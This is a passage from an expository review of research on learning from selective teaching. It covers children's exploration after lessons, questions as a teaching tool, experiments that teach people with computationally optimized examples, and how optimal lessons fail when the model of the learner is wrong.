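| A lesson for another child | 3.9 | 60% | 0.75 |
| A lesson for the child's parent | 5.3 | 37% | 1.31 |
| An adult squeaking the toy for fun | 5.1 | 36% | 1.00 |

Children explored less after overhearing a lesson for another child, but not after overhearing one for an adult. The second group may have paid less attention because the lesson was for their parent. Bonawitz and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but they note that both groups were equally likely to learn how to make the toy squeak.

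### Replications and limits

The effect appears in children as young as 2. In *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration* (2016), Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 77 American toddlers and a soft toy that beeped. The toddlers spent 66% of their playing time on the beeper after a lesson, compared with 48% after an interrupted lesson and 47% after an apparent accident.

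They then compared 30 toddlers from a large American city with 36 from Yucatec Mayan villages in Mexico, where children learn mostly by watching adults and are seldom taught explicitly. The experimenter either taught the child to use the beeper or pressed it absently while talking on the phone. Mayan toddlers tried 4.2 kinds of action after the lesson and 5.4 after the phone call. American toddlers tried 2.9 and 5.5. The size of this gap did not differ reliably between the two groups, though it was larger for the Americans in this sample.

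Age made a difference only among the Mayan children. After a lesson, the older half spent 85% of their time on the beeper and the younger half 49%. The comparison includes only 17 children, but the difference would make sense if Mayan children learn what to expect from a lesson as adults begin to speak to them more. Shneidman, Gaskins and Woodward found in *Child-directed teaching and social learning at 18 months of age* that direct teaching increased imitation among American infants but made no difference among Yucatec Mayan infants. Experience therefore seems to affect when children start to make the inference, even though they don't need formal schooling to make it.

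*Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) tested whether the narrowing depends on the demonstration, in a Hungarian experiment with 148 preschoolers. An adult either demonstrated one of a toy's four functions or let the child find one. The adult then either said "This is how this toy can be played with!" or said nothing informative about the toy.

| How the child learned the function | Adult's comment | Kinds of action | Share of time on that function | Other functions found, out of 3 |
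|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult demonstrated it | "This is how…" | 4.4 | 52% | 0.72 |
| Child found it | "This is how…" | 5.8 | 53% | 1.09 |
| Adult demonstrated it | uninformative | 6.2 | 29% | 1.34 |
| Child found it | uninformative | 6.1 | 43% | 1.03 |

The comment kept children on the function in both cases, but they tried clearly fewer kinds of action only when the adult had also chosen what to show. Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching and exploration complement each other. The result fits the argument from omission quite well, since a child who stumbles on a function has no reason to think that a teacher selected it from the others. Zsoldos and Király describe a similar result from Xu and Tenenbaum's study of word learning. Children took a new word to cover only objects of exactly the same kind when a teacher applied it to three identical objects, but they used the word more broadly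 when they had picked three identical objects themselves, because they treated the similarity as a coincidence.

The Hungarian result is less clear-cut for two reasons. The difference in how many functions children found was not significant in the main analysis, though children who saw a full lesson did find fewer than the baseline group. The experimenters also replaced ten children who were unwilling or unable to find a function on their own, which may have made the groups that explored first look more adventurous.

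Children's expectations about an object can outweigh what the teacher says about it. *Flexible Minds in Context* (Sebree, 2026), a bachelor's thesis with 220 children, compared an adult who said "This is how my toy works" with one who said "I wonder how this toy works". The adult turned on a light either by pressing a button or by waving a finger in the air above it. Children who saw the press spent 83% of their time pressing, while those who saw the wave spent 24% of theirs waving. The adult's words made no reliable difference to either figure. They affected how many other actions children tried, but only after the wave. Perhaps the wording matters only when the demonstration is puzzling, because a light with an obvious button otherwise leaves too little to explore.

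None of these experiments shows exactly what children conclude. Shneidman and colleagues list three possibilities: the toy does only this, this is the best thing it does, or this is how one is supposed to play with it. Any of these conclusions would lead to the same narrow play, but the difference matters for a student. Concluding that no other method exists is a mistake about mathematics, unlike concluding that no other method is on the exam.

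### When the teacher has left something out

Learners could protect themselves by keeping track of which teachers tell them everything. Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014), in *Sins of omission*, tested this with 6- and 7-year-olds. Each child first explored a toy until they knew all its functions. Some had a toy with four functions, including a windup mechanism, and others had a nearly identical toy with only the windup mechanism. Then a puppet teacher showed a puppet student only the windup mechanism. Both groups saw the same accurate lesson, but the children who knew about the other three functions rated the teacher much less helpful, by about 1.1 standard deviations.

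In the second experiment, the same teacher brought out a new toy with four functions and demonstrated one. MIT News' *The whole truth* reports that children who had caught the teacher leaving things out explored this toy much more thoroughly than those who had seen a complete lesson. In terms of the formula, they had lowered their estimate of p for this teacher.

Younger children are less able to judge when a teacher has left out too much. Gweon and Asaba (2018), in *Order Matters*, had children rate two teachers, one who showed a toy's only function and one who showed just one of a toy's four functions. Six- and 7-year-olds rated the incomplete teacher lower whichever they saw first. Four- and 5-year-olds did so only if they had seen the complete teacher first. When 4-year-olds had seen both and had to choose between them, they preferred the complete one. Younger children seem to care about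 completeness but have trouble imagining a better lesson without an example.

Research on language shows the same difficulty. When 4-year-olds see a picture of a cat, a cow and a dog all sleeping, they accept the sentence "the cat and the cow are sleeping" but reject "only the cat and the cow are sleeping". The word "only" makes them consider the animal the speaker left out.

Since 2-year-olds already explore less after a lesson, children may spend several years trusting lessons to be complete before they can reliably tell when one isn't. The children who spotted the omission in these experiments also had the advantage of already knowing what the toy could do. Students new to a subject rarely know enough to check a lesson for omissions this way.

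### Questions that point without closing off

A teacher can draw attention to one thing without implying that there is nothing else to learn. In *Questioning supports effective transmission of knowledge and increased exploratory learning* (2018), Yu and colleagues compared three ways of introducing a toy to 180 children aged 4 to 6: direct instruction from a knowledgeable teacher, a question from a knowledgeable teacher, and the same question from a naive person. Instruction conveyed the information but reduced exploration. The knowledgeable teacher's question also conveyed the information, and it encouraged children to explore and learn more, even if they only overheard it being asked of someone else. The naive person's question did not have these effects.

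The argument from omission suggests why. If a person who knows the answer asks what a button does, the child can infer that the button is worth pressing. But nobody expects a question to list everything a toy does, so the child learns nothing about the buttons the question leaves out. If the person doesn't know the answer, the child can't even infer that the button they asked about is worth pressing.

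Questions can also help children learn about things other than toys. In *Pedagogical Questions Promote Causal Learning in Preschoolers*, Daubert, Yu and colleagues (2020) read 72 preschoolers storybooks about how states of mind can affect the body. Children learned more when questions replaced some of the instruction than from instruction alone. However, the study did not include questions from someone who didn't know the answer, so the benefit may come from being asked any question.

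Bonawitz and colleagues suggest an even simpler remedy, letting the learner investigate first and teaching afterwards. Teachers can also say what they intend. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* describes a study in which children copied pointless steps more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it". A teacher who says "this is one of the things it does" gives the child no grounds to conclude that it does nothing else.

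### Four pairings of teacher and learner

The teacher may or may not select examples to help, and the learner may or may not assume that the teacher does, which gives four pairings. The table uses the earlier example of a toy with a 50% chance of having a light, and a lesson that shows only the squeak. If the toy had a light, a teacher who selects examples to help would show it nine times out of ten. The other teacher always shows only the squeak.

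| Teacher | Learner | Learner's belief in a light | True chance of a light | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| selects to help | assumes selection | 9% | 9% | stops looking, and is usually right |
| selects to help | takes examples literally | 50% | 9% | keeps looking, usually for nothing |
| doesn't select | takes examples literally | 50% | 50% | keeps looking, and often finds it |
| doesn't select | assumes selection | 9% | 50% | stops looking, and often misses it |

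Both mismatches hurt the learner, but one is easier to recover from. A literal learner with a helpful teacher wastes some effort testing parts that do nothing, but each test brings its beliefs closer to the truth. A learner who wrongly assumes that the teacher deliberately chose what to show and leave out stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake.

People change their behavior when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho and colleagues had people move through a grid whose colored tiles could be safe or harmful. Some only had to do the task, while others had to show an observer which colors were safe. Those who were showing chose more informative routes, such as detours over safe tiles they had no other reason to cross. Standard inverse reinforcement learning programs, which make no allowance for teaching, learned more from these demonstrations than from ordinary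 performance. A learner can therefore benefit from a helpful teacher even if it takes the demonstrations literally.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two mistakes a robot can make when it learns what a person wants. It can take a teacher literally, or it can treat ordinary behavior as teaching. The first mistake is never worse than the second. A literal robot, which assumes the person is just doing the task, does at least as well when the person is actually teaching, because the teacher chooses actions that help a literal learner. When the person is just doing the task, the literal robot's assumption is correct, so a robot that assumes teaching can't do better on average. In tests on the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues, the literal robot did better even when people had been trying to teach. People who teach evidently don't follow the mathematical model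 of a teacher closely enough for a robot to rely on it.

*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) gives a similar warning about programs that learn from people's corrections to images. Modeling why the teacher chose an example can help a program learn, but the benefit can disappear if the teacher doesn't choose examples the way the model assumes.

The literal reading is therefore a sensible default, but not always the best choice. Milli and Dragan compared average accuracy, and some errors do more harm than others. A child who keeps exploring a toy loses a few minutes, but one who keeps sampling berries after a parent has pointed out the safe ones may be poisoned. A learner who correctly assumes that the teacher selected the examples also needs fewer of them, as with the three berries.

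### What students assume about an automated tutor

There is little direct evidence on whether students make these inferences about a program. The toy experiments, including those from 2025 and 2026, had a person or a puppet as the teacher. Applying their results to software is an extrapolation, and it may not hold for older students.

A student has good reason to treat gaps in a lesson as meaningful if they believe that the tutor knows the subject and picks each exercise for them, but not if they think a program draws exercises at random from a bank. The overheard lessons suggest that the apparent audience may also matter. A student may trust a recorded course to be complete if it seems meant for people like them, but not if it seems meant for experts.

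Adaptive tutors risk misleading students because they skip what they estimate the student already knows. Suppose a tutor wrongly estimates that a student knows some quadratic equations have no real solutions, so it gives only equations that do. A student who infers nothing from the omission is left with a gap, but one who assumes the tutor would have shown every important case may conclude that all quadratics have real solutions. The tutor never stated this false belief and isn't checking for it.

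Repeating a question can also mislead a learner. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020), in *Children change their answers in response to neutral follow-up questions*, found that children revise an answer when someone who knows the right one simply asks again. This is reasonable if teachers mostly repeat a question after a wrong answer. Suppose a student is 80% sure of an answer and believes that the tutor asks again after 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the tutor asks again, the student's confidence should fall to 31%. But if the tutor repeats every question on a timetable, the repetition is no evidence of a mistake, and the student may give up a correct answer. The tutor can prevent this by explaining why it is asking again.

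## Experiments that teach people with optimized examples

A lesson that is optimal for a modeled learner may teach people poorly. To test this, several research groups used a program to optimize a lesson for a cognitive model, then gave that lesson to people. Most of these learners came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments, and most took the test right after the lesson.

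### Short and long lines

Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, taught 600 people to sort lines into two categories by length. On a scale from 0 to 1, the boundary was at 0.5, but the categories overlapped, so a line near the boundary could belong to either. Even the best possible classifier would have been right only 78.4% of the time. Each person saw 20 labeled lines and then sorted 60 without feedback.

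The modeled learner compares a new line with the examples it remembers. The more similar an example is, the more it adds to the total for its category. If L is the total for "long" and S the total for "short", then

P(learner answers "long") = L^γ / (L^γ + S^γ)

The exponent γ represents how much of its memory the learner can use when it decides. Patil and colleagues fitted γ to earlier data from people and got about 4.8, then created a second learner with γ set to 48. If L is 20% larger than S, the first learner answers "long" 71% of the time and the second almost always does. The first learner therefore needs examples that make the two totals very different.

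| Lesson | Position of the examples | Predicted accuracy, limited memory | Predicted accuracy, large memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far clumps | around 0.13 and 0.87 | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| Spread | evenly spaced outward from the boundary | 73.9% | 78.4% |
| Near clumps | around 0.43 and 0.57 | 60.3% | 78.4% |
| Random | anywhere | 66.8% | 73.8% |

With the fitted values, the limited learner classifies a test line of length 0.8 as long 97% of the time after seeing the far clumps, but 70% of the time after seeing the near ones.

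People did best after the far clumps and the spread lesson, with no reliable difference between the two. They did worst after the near clumps, even worse than after random examples. Yet a teacher who believed that people had the larger memory could have chosen the near clumps as an optimal lesson. Eyesight probably wasn't the problem, since 97% of participants could tell which of two lines from the near clumps was longer when the lines were side by side.

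Zhu later reported 72.5% for the optimized lesson and 69.8% for random examples, a small gain of 2.7 points compared with the almost nine points the model had predicted.

The optimized lessons also had cleaner labels. Every line above 0.5 was labeled long, while the random lessons included some lines with the less likely label. Psychologists call such tidying idealization. In NIPS's published reviews of *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, one reviewer objected that the method had assumed idealized labels from the start, and another called random teaching a low bar. Patil and colleagues replied that the optimization itself had moved the examples away from the boundary, which is another form of idealization. Clean labels can't explain the whole result, because the near clumps had them too. But the spread lesson imitated a procedure that psychologists had already designed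 by hand, so optimization matched a sensible existing lesson but did not beat it.

### Where people start when they teach a cutoff

When Khan and colleagues had 31 people teach a robot which objects it could grasp, 48% began with extreme cases and worked inward, 42% went through the objects in order from one end to the other, and 10% showed only graspable objects. None began at the boundary, but when 32 people taught a rule about lines, 56% started there.

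The difference may come from how many features the learner could attend to. An object has a weight, a color and a texture as well as a size, and a learner who doesn't know which of these matters can draw the wrong conclusion from two similar objects. Khan and colleagues used this idea to justify starting with extreme examples.

Suppose a cutoff of 0.5 on one feature decides the label, and the teacher shows one example on each side, equally far from the cutoff. Let g be the gap between the examples on that feature, and c the sum of their gaps on all the irrelevant features. The learner picks at random from all the cutoffs, on any feature, that separate the two examples. It picks the right feature with probability g/(g + c) and then misclassifies a share g/4 of new items on average. If it picks a wrong feature, it misclassifies half of them. So

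average error = (g²/4 + c/2) / (g + c)

With no irrelevant features, c is 0 and the smallest gap is best. With one irrelevant feature on which the examples differ by 1/3, the best gap is about 0.55. This puts the examples near 0.23 and 0.77 and leaves an error of 27%. Examples right at the boundary would leave an error of almost 50%, because nearly every cutoff that separates them is on the wrong feature. With ten such features, the best gap is 0.88. Later examples rule out the irrelevant features, so the teacher can gradually choose examples closer to the boundary.

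This justification also assumes that the teacher wants the learner to do as well as possible after every example, not only at the end. The same order helps some programs for a different reason. Zhu and colleagues note that perceptrons, simple classifiers that are adjusted after each mistake, have much better guarantees on learning speed if they are trained first on examples far from the boundary.

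In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz found that people without instructions taught a robot less efficiently than an optimal teacher in several respects, but taught much faster when they were shown the optimal strategy and used it.

### Teaching image categories

Photographs have no obvious scale like length, so the teacher must first work out which features people use. Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, taught three tasks to Mechanical Turk workers: recognizing an invented insect species (780 workers), telling butterflies from moths (300), and picking out an endangered woodpecker (520). For the butterflies, they asked 60 other workers to label 160 images and used software to arrange the images on a map where a straight line approximated each worker's rule. The hypothesis class was a sample of 15 of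 these lines, plus the line that best separated butterflies from moths.

The modeled learner holds one rule at a time until an example contradicts it, then switches to another at random, favoring rules with a better record. Each mistake reduces a rule's weight in that choice, and confident mistakes reduce it more than narrow ones. With the settings used for the workers, a mistake with a confidence score of 1 leaves a rule with 12% of its weight, while a mistake with a score of 0.1 leaves it with 45%. An easy image can therefore discredit a bad rule more thoroughly than a borderline image can. At each step, the program picked the image that most reduced the expected error, and it tended to begin with easy images without being instructed to.

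In all three tasks, workers who received this lesson classified new images better than workers who received none. Singla and colleagues also compared the lesson with random images and with a set-cover lesson designed for a learner who never makes mistakes. For the insects, it beat both at a significance level of 0.05. For the woodpeckers, it clearly beat the set-cover lesson (p = 0.002), but its lead over random images could more easily be chance (p = 0.07). The significance tests compared group averages, so they rest on few data points, and each worker was tested on only 10 or 16 images.

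Teachers usually explain an example as well as label it. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) extended this method to more than two categories and added heat maps highlighting the parts of an image that identified its category. The program also favored images with heat maps that looked easy to read, and typical images, because the earlier method tended to pick oddities. About 40 people took each version of the lesson, which showed them 20 images and then tested them on 20 more. The table shows their average test scores.

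| Task | Random images, labels only | Random images, heat maps | Optimized images, labels only | Optimized images, heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five butterfly species | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Retina scans, healthy or with one of two conditions | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Three Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |
| Same characters, revised learner model | not tested | not tested | 53.1% | 65.4% |

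With random images, the heat maps raised scores in all three tasks, by 2, 12 and 12 points. Among people who saw heat maps, optimizing the choice of images raised scores by 1 point for butterflies and 10 for retina scans, but lowered them by 13 for Chinese characters. On the retina scans, optimized images with heat maps beat random images without them by 21 points, but about half of that gain came from the heat maps.

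In the failed lesson, the fourth image was an unusual handwritten version of the character that learners had just seen. Most of them got it wrong, and they later did worse on that character in the test. The program judged similarity using a neural network's features, which evidently didn't match what people saw. Everyone given this lesson also saw the same sequence, so one bad choice affected the whole group, whereas random lessons differed from person to person.

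Mac Aodha and colleagues then asked 51 workers to group the characters by appearance and rebuilt the learner model from their answers. They also rated the heat maps by hand. The revised lesson beat random images with heat maps by 6.5 points, though the experiment can't show which of the two changes was responsible.

### Ordering chemistry diagrams

Chemistry students have to recognize the same molecule in different kinds of diagram. A Lewis structure shows atoms as letters with lines and dots, while a space-filling model shows them as colored spheres. In *Machine Beats Human at Sequencing Visuals for Perceptual-Fluency Practice*, Sen, Patel and colleagues (2018) gave people 60 practice problems in which they judged whether two diagrams showed the same molecule.

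The learner model was a small neural network that reviewed the last few problems after each new one. Sen and colleagues tuned it so that its average test score matched that of chemistry undergraduates who had practiced with feedback. The program started from a sequence of problems written by an expert on perceptual learning and replaced them one at a time whenever this lowered the network's error. The experiment had 325 participants, not counting those who failed attention checks.

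| Sequence | People | Before practice | During practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 100 | 69.5% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| Expert's | 117 | 71.3% | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| Random | 108 | 69.4% | 70.3% | 71.1% |

The optimized sequence did best on the final test, which used molecules that hadn't appeared in practice. Sen and colleagues report that it beat the expert's sequence by 0.16 standard deviations and the random one by 0.14. Their standard errors imply raw differences closer to 0.3, which is still a small effect. The expert's sequence was also a weak baseline, since people who used it improved by only 0.4 points.

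People who received the optimized sequence made more mistakes during practice. Sen and colleagues interpret this as a desirable difficulty, meaning one that lowers performance at first but improves learning. In the line experiment, by contrast, people given the far clumps were right 90% of the time during the lesson, more often than any other group, and still did well on the test. How well people do during practice is therefore a poor guide to which lesson is better.

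In a follow-up study, *Using Machine Learning to Overcome the Expert Blind Spot for Perceptual Fluency*, Rau, Sen and Zhu (2019) used the same two designed sequences as homework in a university chemistry course. Among the 38 students they analyzed, the optimized sequence produced larger average gains on a score that combined accuracy with speed. This advantage held for students with less prior knowledge, but those with more prior knowledge gained more from the expert's sequence.

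This makes sense because the learner model came from data on novices. The optimized sequence included problems that a student could solve by counting atoms or knowing which color stood for which element. Rau and colleagues suggest that experts overlook these skills because they find them obvious. The pattern needs confirmation because it comes from only 38 students.

### Planning when the learner's state is hidden

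All of these lessons were fixed in advance. A tutor can also ask questions along the way, but each question takes time that the tutor could have spent teaching. Suppose a student has one of two equally likely misconceptions, and each takes 10 seconds to correct, so correcting both takes 20 seconds. If a 4-second question reveals which one the student has, asking first takes 14 seconds. If the question takes 12 seconds, asking first takes 22 seconds, and it is quicker to correct both.

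*Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning* (2016), by Rafferty and colleagues, treats teaching as a series of such choices. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't directly see the state it is trying to change, which here is the learner's knowledge. The teacher assigns probabilities to the possible states, updates them after each answer, and plans ahead. The paper reports that, in two concept-learning tasks with people, this could speed up learning compared with baseline teaching. *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning* (Brückner and Nioche, 2020) partially replicated the model, but this does not by itself confirm the model's effect on people.

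Zhou, Nelakurthi and He (2018), in *Unlearn What You Have Learned*, tried another adaptive teacher, based on a model in which each example's influence on the learner fades as new ones arrive. They first estimated each learner's memory by having the learner put shuffled pictures back in order. Then 58 graduate students learned from one of four automated teachers to tell wild animals from domestic ones, among either cats or members of the dog family. The new teacher scored highest in both tasks, ahead of random teaching and the gradient-descent teacher of Liu and colleagues, and was the only one with a positive score for cats.

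Each teacher had about seven students in each task. The score is also questionable, because it subtracts accuracy during the lesson from accuracy on the test. A teacher can raise the score by choosing harder images for the lesson, even if the students learn nothing extra.

### How large and lasting the gains are

Optimized examples usually beat random ones in these experiments, typically by 1 to 10 percentage points. The evidence that they beat a good human-designed lesson is much weaker. The evenly spread lines did as well as the optimized clumps. The expert's chemistry sequence did worse than the program's on Mechanical Turk but suited the better-prepared students in the course.

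The early effects have only partly replicated. Mac Aodha and colleagues effectively retested Singla and colleagues' method by comparing optimized images with random ones, using labels alone. Optimized images made no difference for butterflies, but improved results by 14 points for retina scans and 5 for Chinese characters. The chemistry follow-up reproduced the average advantage with real students, but not all of them benefited. Few studies have directly repeated an earlier experiment with new participants, because later work has mostly introduced new teachers and tasks.

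The tasks are also far simpler than most school subjects. The line, image and chemistry lessons consisted of a few dozen quick judgments, each with a short answer that a program could mark. None required a student to build an argument or solve a problem in several steps. The learners on Mechanical Turk were paid, and many had no other reason to learn the material.

The line, image and chemistry experiments did not include a delayed test, so they can't show whether the gains last. This matters especially for the claim about desirable difficulties, because the benefits of harder practice often appear only later, while people taught with an easy lesson could do well on an immediate test but forget sooner. Trials of review scheduling address retention more directly, but they optimize when people see an item again, not which examples they see.

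Most of the tests measured a limited kind of transfer, because people had to classify images or molecules they hadn't seen in the lesson. Rau and colleagues didn't test whether recognizing diagrams faster helped students learn chemistry, which is the reason for teaching that skill.

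## How an optimal lesson fails when the learner model is wrong

A lesson that is optimal for the modeled learner may be a poor one for the real learner, as Mac Aodha and colleagues found with Chinese characters. Misspecification is any difference between the learner model and the real learner. Every model of a person is misspecified to some degree. Some errors in the model do almost no harm, while others leave the learner farther from the target than if there had been no lesson.

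### A wrong guess about the penalty

After one example with item x and label y, a ridge regression learner that fits y = θx settles on

θ = xy / (x² + λ)

Suppose again that the target is 2 and the teacher believes the penalty weight λ is 1, so the optimal label for x = 1 is 4. If λ is really 0, the learner doesn't shrink its weight, which ends at 4. If λ is really 3, the weight ends at 1.

The teacher could also have shown x = 10 with a label of 20.2. Both lessons use one example and bring the modeled learner to exactly 2, so by the teacher's own measure they are equally good. For other learners, they are very different:

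| Lesson | Result if λ = 0 | Result if λ = 1 | Result if λ = 3 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, label 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| x = 1, label 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| x = 10, label 20.2 | 2.02 | 2 | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| x = 10, true label 20 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.94 | 0.06 |

Zhu and colleagues point out that a teacher who is unsure of λ can't teach the target exactly with any finite lesson. The table shows how much the error depends on the item. At x = 1, the safest label for a λ anywhere from 0 to 3 is 3.2, which still leaves an error of up to 1.2. At x = 10, the largest error falls to 0.04 because λ is small compared with x². The true label then works almost as well for any λ in this range.

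### A wrong learning rate

A gradient-descent learner with one weight can reach the target in one step if the item suits its learning rate. If the teacher assumes a rate of r′ and the true rate is r, the result is instead

new error = (1 − r/r′) × old error

Suppose the learner starts at a weight of 1, the target is 3 and the teacher assumes a rate of 0.25. The teacher therefore keeps showing x = 2 with its true label of 6.

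| True rate | Ratio of true to assumed rate | Error multiplied by | Weight after one, two and three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2, 2.5, 2.75 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 3, 3, 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 5, 1, 5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2 | 7, −5, 19 |

A learner that is half as fast as the teacher assumes still approaches the target, halving its error with each example. A learner twice as fast as assumed jumps back and forth across the target forever, and the error of one three times as fast grows with every correct example.

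A teacher who knows only a range for the gradient learner's rate can choose an item that works across that range. If the rate is between 0.1 and 0.4, x = 2 is the safest choice, and it removes at least 40% of the error at every step. A wider range requires a smaller item. With x = 1, the learner improves more slowly, but the lesson works for any rate below 2, eight times the assumed value. The ridge learner was the opposite case, since large items protected it from a wrong penalty.

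### Prior beliefs and learning speed

*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) compares the effects of several mistakes a teacher can make when teaching a learner that gives each hypothesis a score. The starting scores are the learner's prior. Each example that contradicts a hypothesis multiplies its score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. If η is 1, a single contradiction eliminates a hypothesis. The learner picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its score. The teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that brings the learner's expected error down to ε.

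Suppose the teacher knows η but misjudges the prior. If each estimated starting score is between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the real one, then

learner's error ≤ ε × (1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁)

If the teacher's estimates are off by up to 50% in either direction, the final error is at most three times the intended error ε, for example 0.3% instead of 0.1%. The lesson is no longer than a fully informed teacher would need to reach a third of ε. These bounds hold because each example multiplies the real score and the teacher's estimate by the same factor, so an estimate that is 50% too high at the start is still 50% too high at the end.

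This protection doesn't cover a hypothesis that the teacher has left out. If the teacher gives a starting score of zero to something the learner believes, δ₁ is 1 and the bound becomes infinite. A tutor can therefore be quite wrong about how common a misconception is and still be protected, as long as the tutor knows it exists.

No similar bound exists for the learning rate. Devidze and colleagues proved that for a mistake of any size, some teaching problem exists where the lesson leaves the learner with an error of about one half. A case with two hypotheses shows why. One is the target, and the other is wrong about every item. The learner considers them equally likely, its true η is 0.5, and the teacher wants an error of about 0.1%.

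| η assumed by the teacher | Examples in the lesson | Learner's actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 | almost zero |
| 0.3 | 20 | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 11% |

A mistake about η compounds with every example. If the teacher assumes η is 0.9, each example leaves the wrong rule with five times the fraction of its score that the teacher expects, so after three examples the score is 125 times what the teacher expects.

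Devidze and colleagues' proof pushes the error up to one half by using a learner with an extreme prior. If η is 0.5 and the teacher assumes 0.6, the learner must start out favoring the wrong rule by about two billion to one. After 31 examples, the teacher believes the error is down to 0.1%, but the learner is still evenly divided between the right rule and the wrong one. Few real students are like this, so the theorem mainly shows that no general guarantee is possible. The table is a better guide to ordinary cases, where a large overestimate of η still does serious harm.

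If the teacher overestimates how fast this learner learns, the learner is undertaught. Underestimating its speed only wastes time, whereas for the gradient learner that was the harmful error. Assuming a slow learner is therefore safe only if the teacher knows what kind of learner it has.

According to Devidze and colleagues, a teacher who assumes the wrong learning rate may stop the lesson at the wrong point, as in the table, or choose the wrong examples. Suppose there are four wrong rules, all equally bad and equally likely. One group of items contradicts three of them, and another group contradicts only the fourth. A teacher who assumes that η is 1 shows one item from each group, since a second contradiction seems pointless. If η is really 0.5, this lesson reduces the four rules' combined score from 4 to 2, while two items from the first group would have reduced it to 1.75.

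In the simulations, stopping at the wrong point appeared to be the main cause of failure. A tutor can avoid this without knowing η by testing the learner and continuing until the answers are good enough.

### Missing labels and noisy features

The teacher can also be wrong about the task. Experts usually label only a sample of the available items, and the teacher then adopts the hypothesis with the fewest errors on that sample as the target. Let d be the most by which any hypothesis's error rate on the sample differs from its true error rate. Devidze and colleagues proved that, with high probability for a random sample,

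learner's error ≤ (ε × Qmax + d) / Q(target)

Qmax is the largest starting score and Q(target) is the starting score of the best hypothesis. With 67 equally likely hypotheses, the bound is ε + 67d, so a sampling error of one percentage point would allow the learner an error of 67%. The bound shows that the damage disappears as the sample grows, but it is little help in deciding how large a sample is enough.

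For the lesson to stay short, the sample must also contain a close substitute for every example in the ideal lesson, and swapping an example for its substitute must not change many of the hypotheses' predictions. The learning rate also has to be below 1. Devidze and colleagues give a case in which two unusual examples make a complete lesson, but a teacher without them needs six examples, and similar cases can need any number. When at most one of 100 berries is poisonous, no berry can substitute for another. Without a label for berry 7, the teacher can't rule out "only berry 7", whatever it shows of the other 99.

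Noisy features are a harder problem. The teacher's software may place an image on one side of a boundary while the learner sees it on the other. The learner then counts the example against a hypothesis that the teacher thought it supported. If this can happen with up to m examples in a lesson for any one hypothesis, the error bound grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − η)^m

When η is 0.5, three such examples multiply the bound by eight. As η approaches 1, this factor grows without limit, because a single misread example can eliminate the target. The theorem also assumes that some hypothesis fits the teacher's version of the data perfectly.

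Devidze and colleagues tested all four kinds of mistake on a simulated learner. The task, based on Singla and colleagues' moths and butterflies, had 160 images and 67 hypotheses that the learner considered equally likely. The true η was 0.5 and the intended error was 0.1%.

| Teacher's mistake | Range tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| prior beliefs | starting scores off by up to 80% | teaching still worked |
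| learning rate | η off by up to 0.4 | high error if too high, very long lessons if too low |
| missing labels | down to half of the images labeled | teaching still worked |
| noisy features | every image moved in a random direction | teaching still worked |

The results agree with the theorems and suggest that the conditions on labels and features can hold in real data. But the experiment used a single set of images with many near neighbors, and no people took part. Random shifts are also a fairly mild error, since they probably partly cancel out across a lesson. The software that misjudged Chinese characters, by contrast, made systematic errors about which ones looked alike.

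### Features the learner doesn't have

Sometimes the learner can't perceive a feature at all. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla studied this problem in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018), for learners who infer a reward function from demonstrations. They measure the possible damage by the teaching risk. Let w* be the true weights of the features. The teaching risk is

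the largest value of w*·v, over all v of length at most 1 that the learner can't perceive

Here v is a difference between two situations, and the learner can't perceive it if the two look identical to it.

Suppose a good route is short and has smooth ground, with weights of 0.8 for shortness and 0.6 for smoothness. The teaching risk is 0.6 if the learner perceives only distance, 0.8 if it perceives only the ground, and zero if it perceives both. A learner that perceives only distance can match the length of every demonstrated route and still choose rough ground. Its loss can be as large as the teaching risk times the largest possible difference between routes.

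More demonstrations don't reduce this risk, because the learner already matches them in every way it can perceive. Haug and colleagues instead have the teacher explain a missing feature before continuing with demonstrations. In this example, if the learner perceives neither feature and the teacher has time to explain only one, the teacher should explain distance, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.6.

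The teaching risk describes the worst case. If the short routes in an area are also smooth, the learner will do well without noticing how smooth the ground is. The mistake will show up only when the learner moves to a place where the short routes are not smooth.

### Learners who make mistakes in checking

A learner can have the right hypotheses and features but still misjudge whether an example fits a hypothesis. Telle and colleagues call this a deductive error, and give it a probability for each pair of concept and item. Suppose the target is "numbers ending in 7" and the teacher wants to rule out "prime numbers". Showing 27 as a positive example should do this, since it ends in 7 but isn't prime. If the learner mistakes 27 for a prime one time in ten, the lesson fails to rule out the primes that often. The teacher would do better to show 13 as a negative example if the learner fails to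 recognize it as prime only one time in a hundred.

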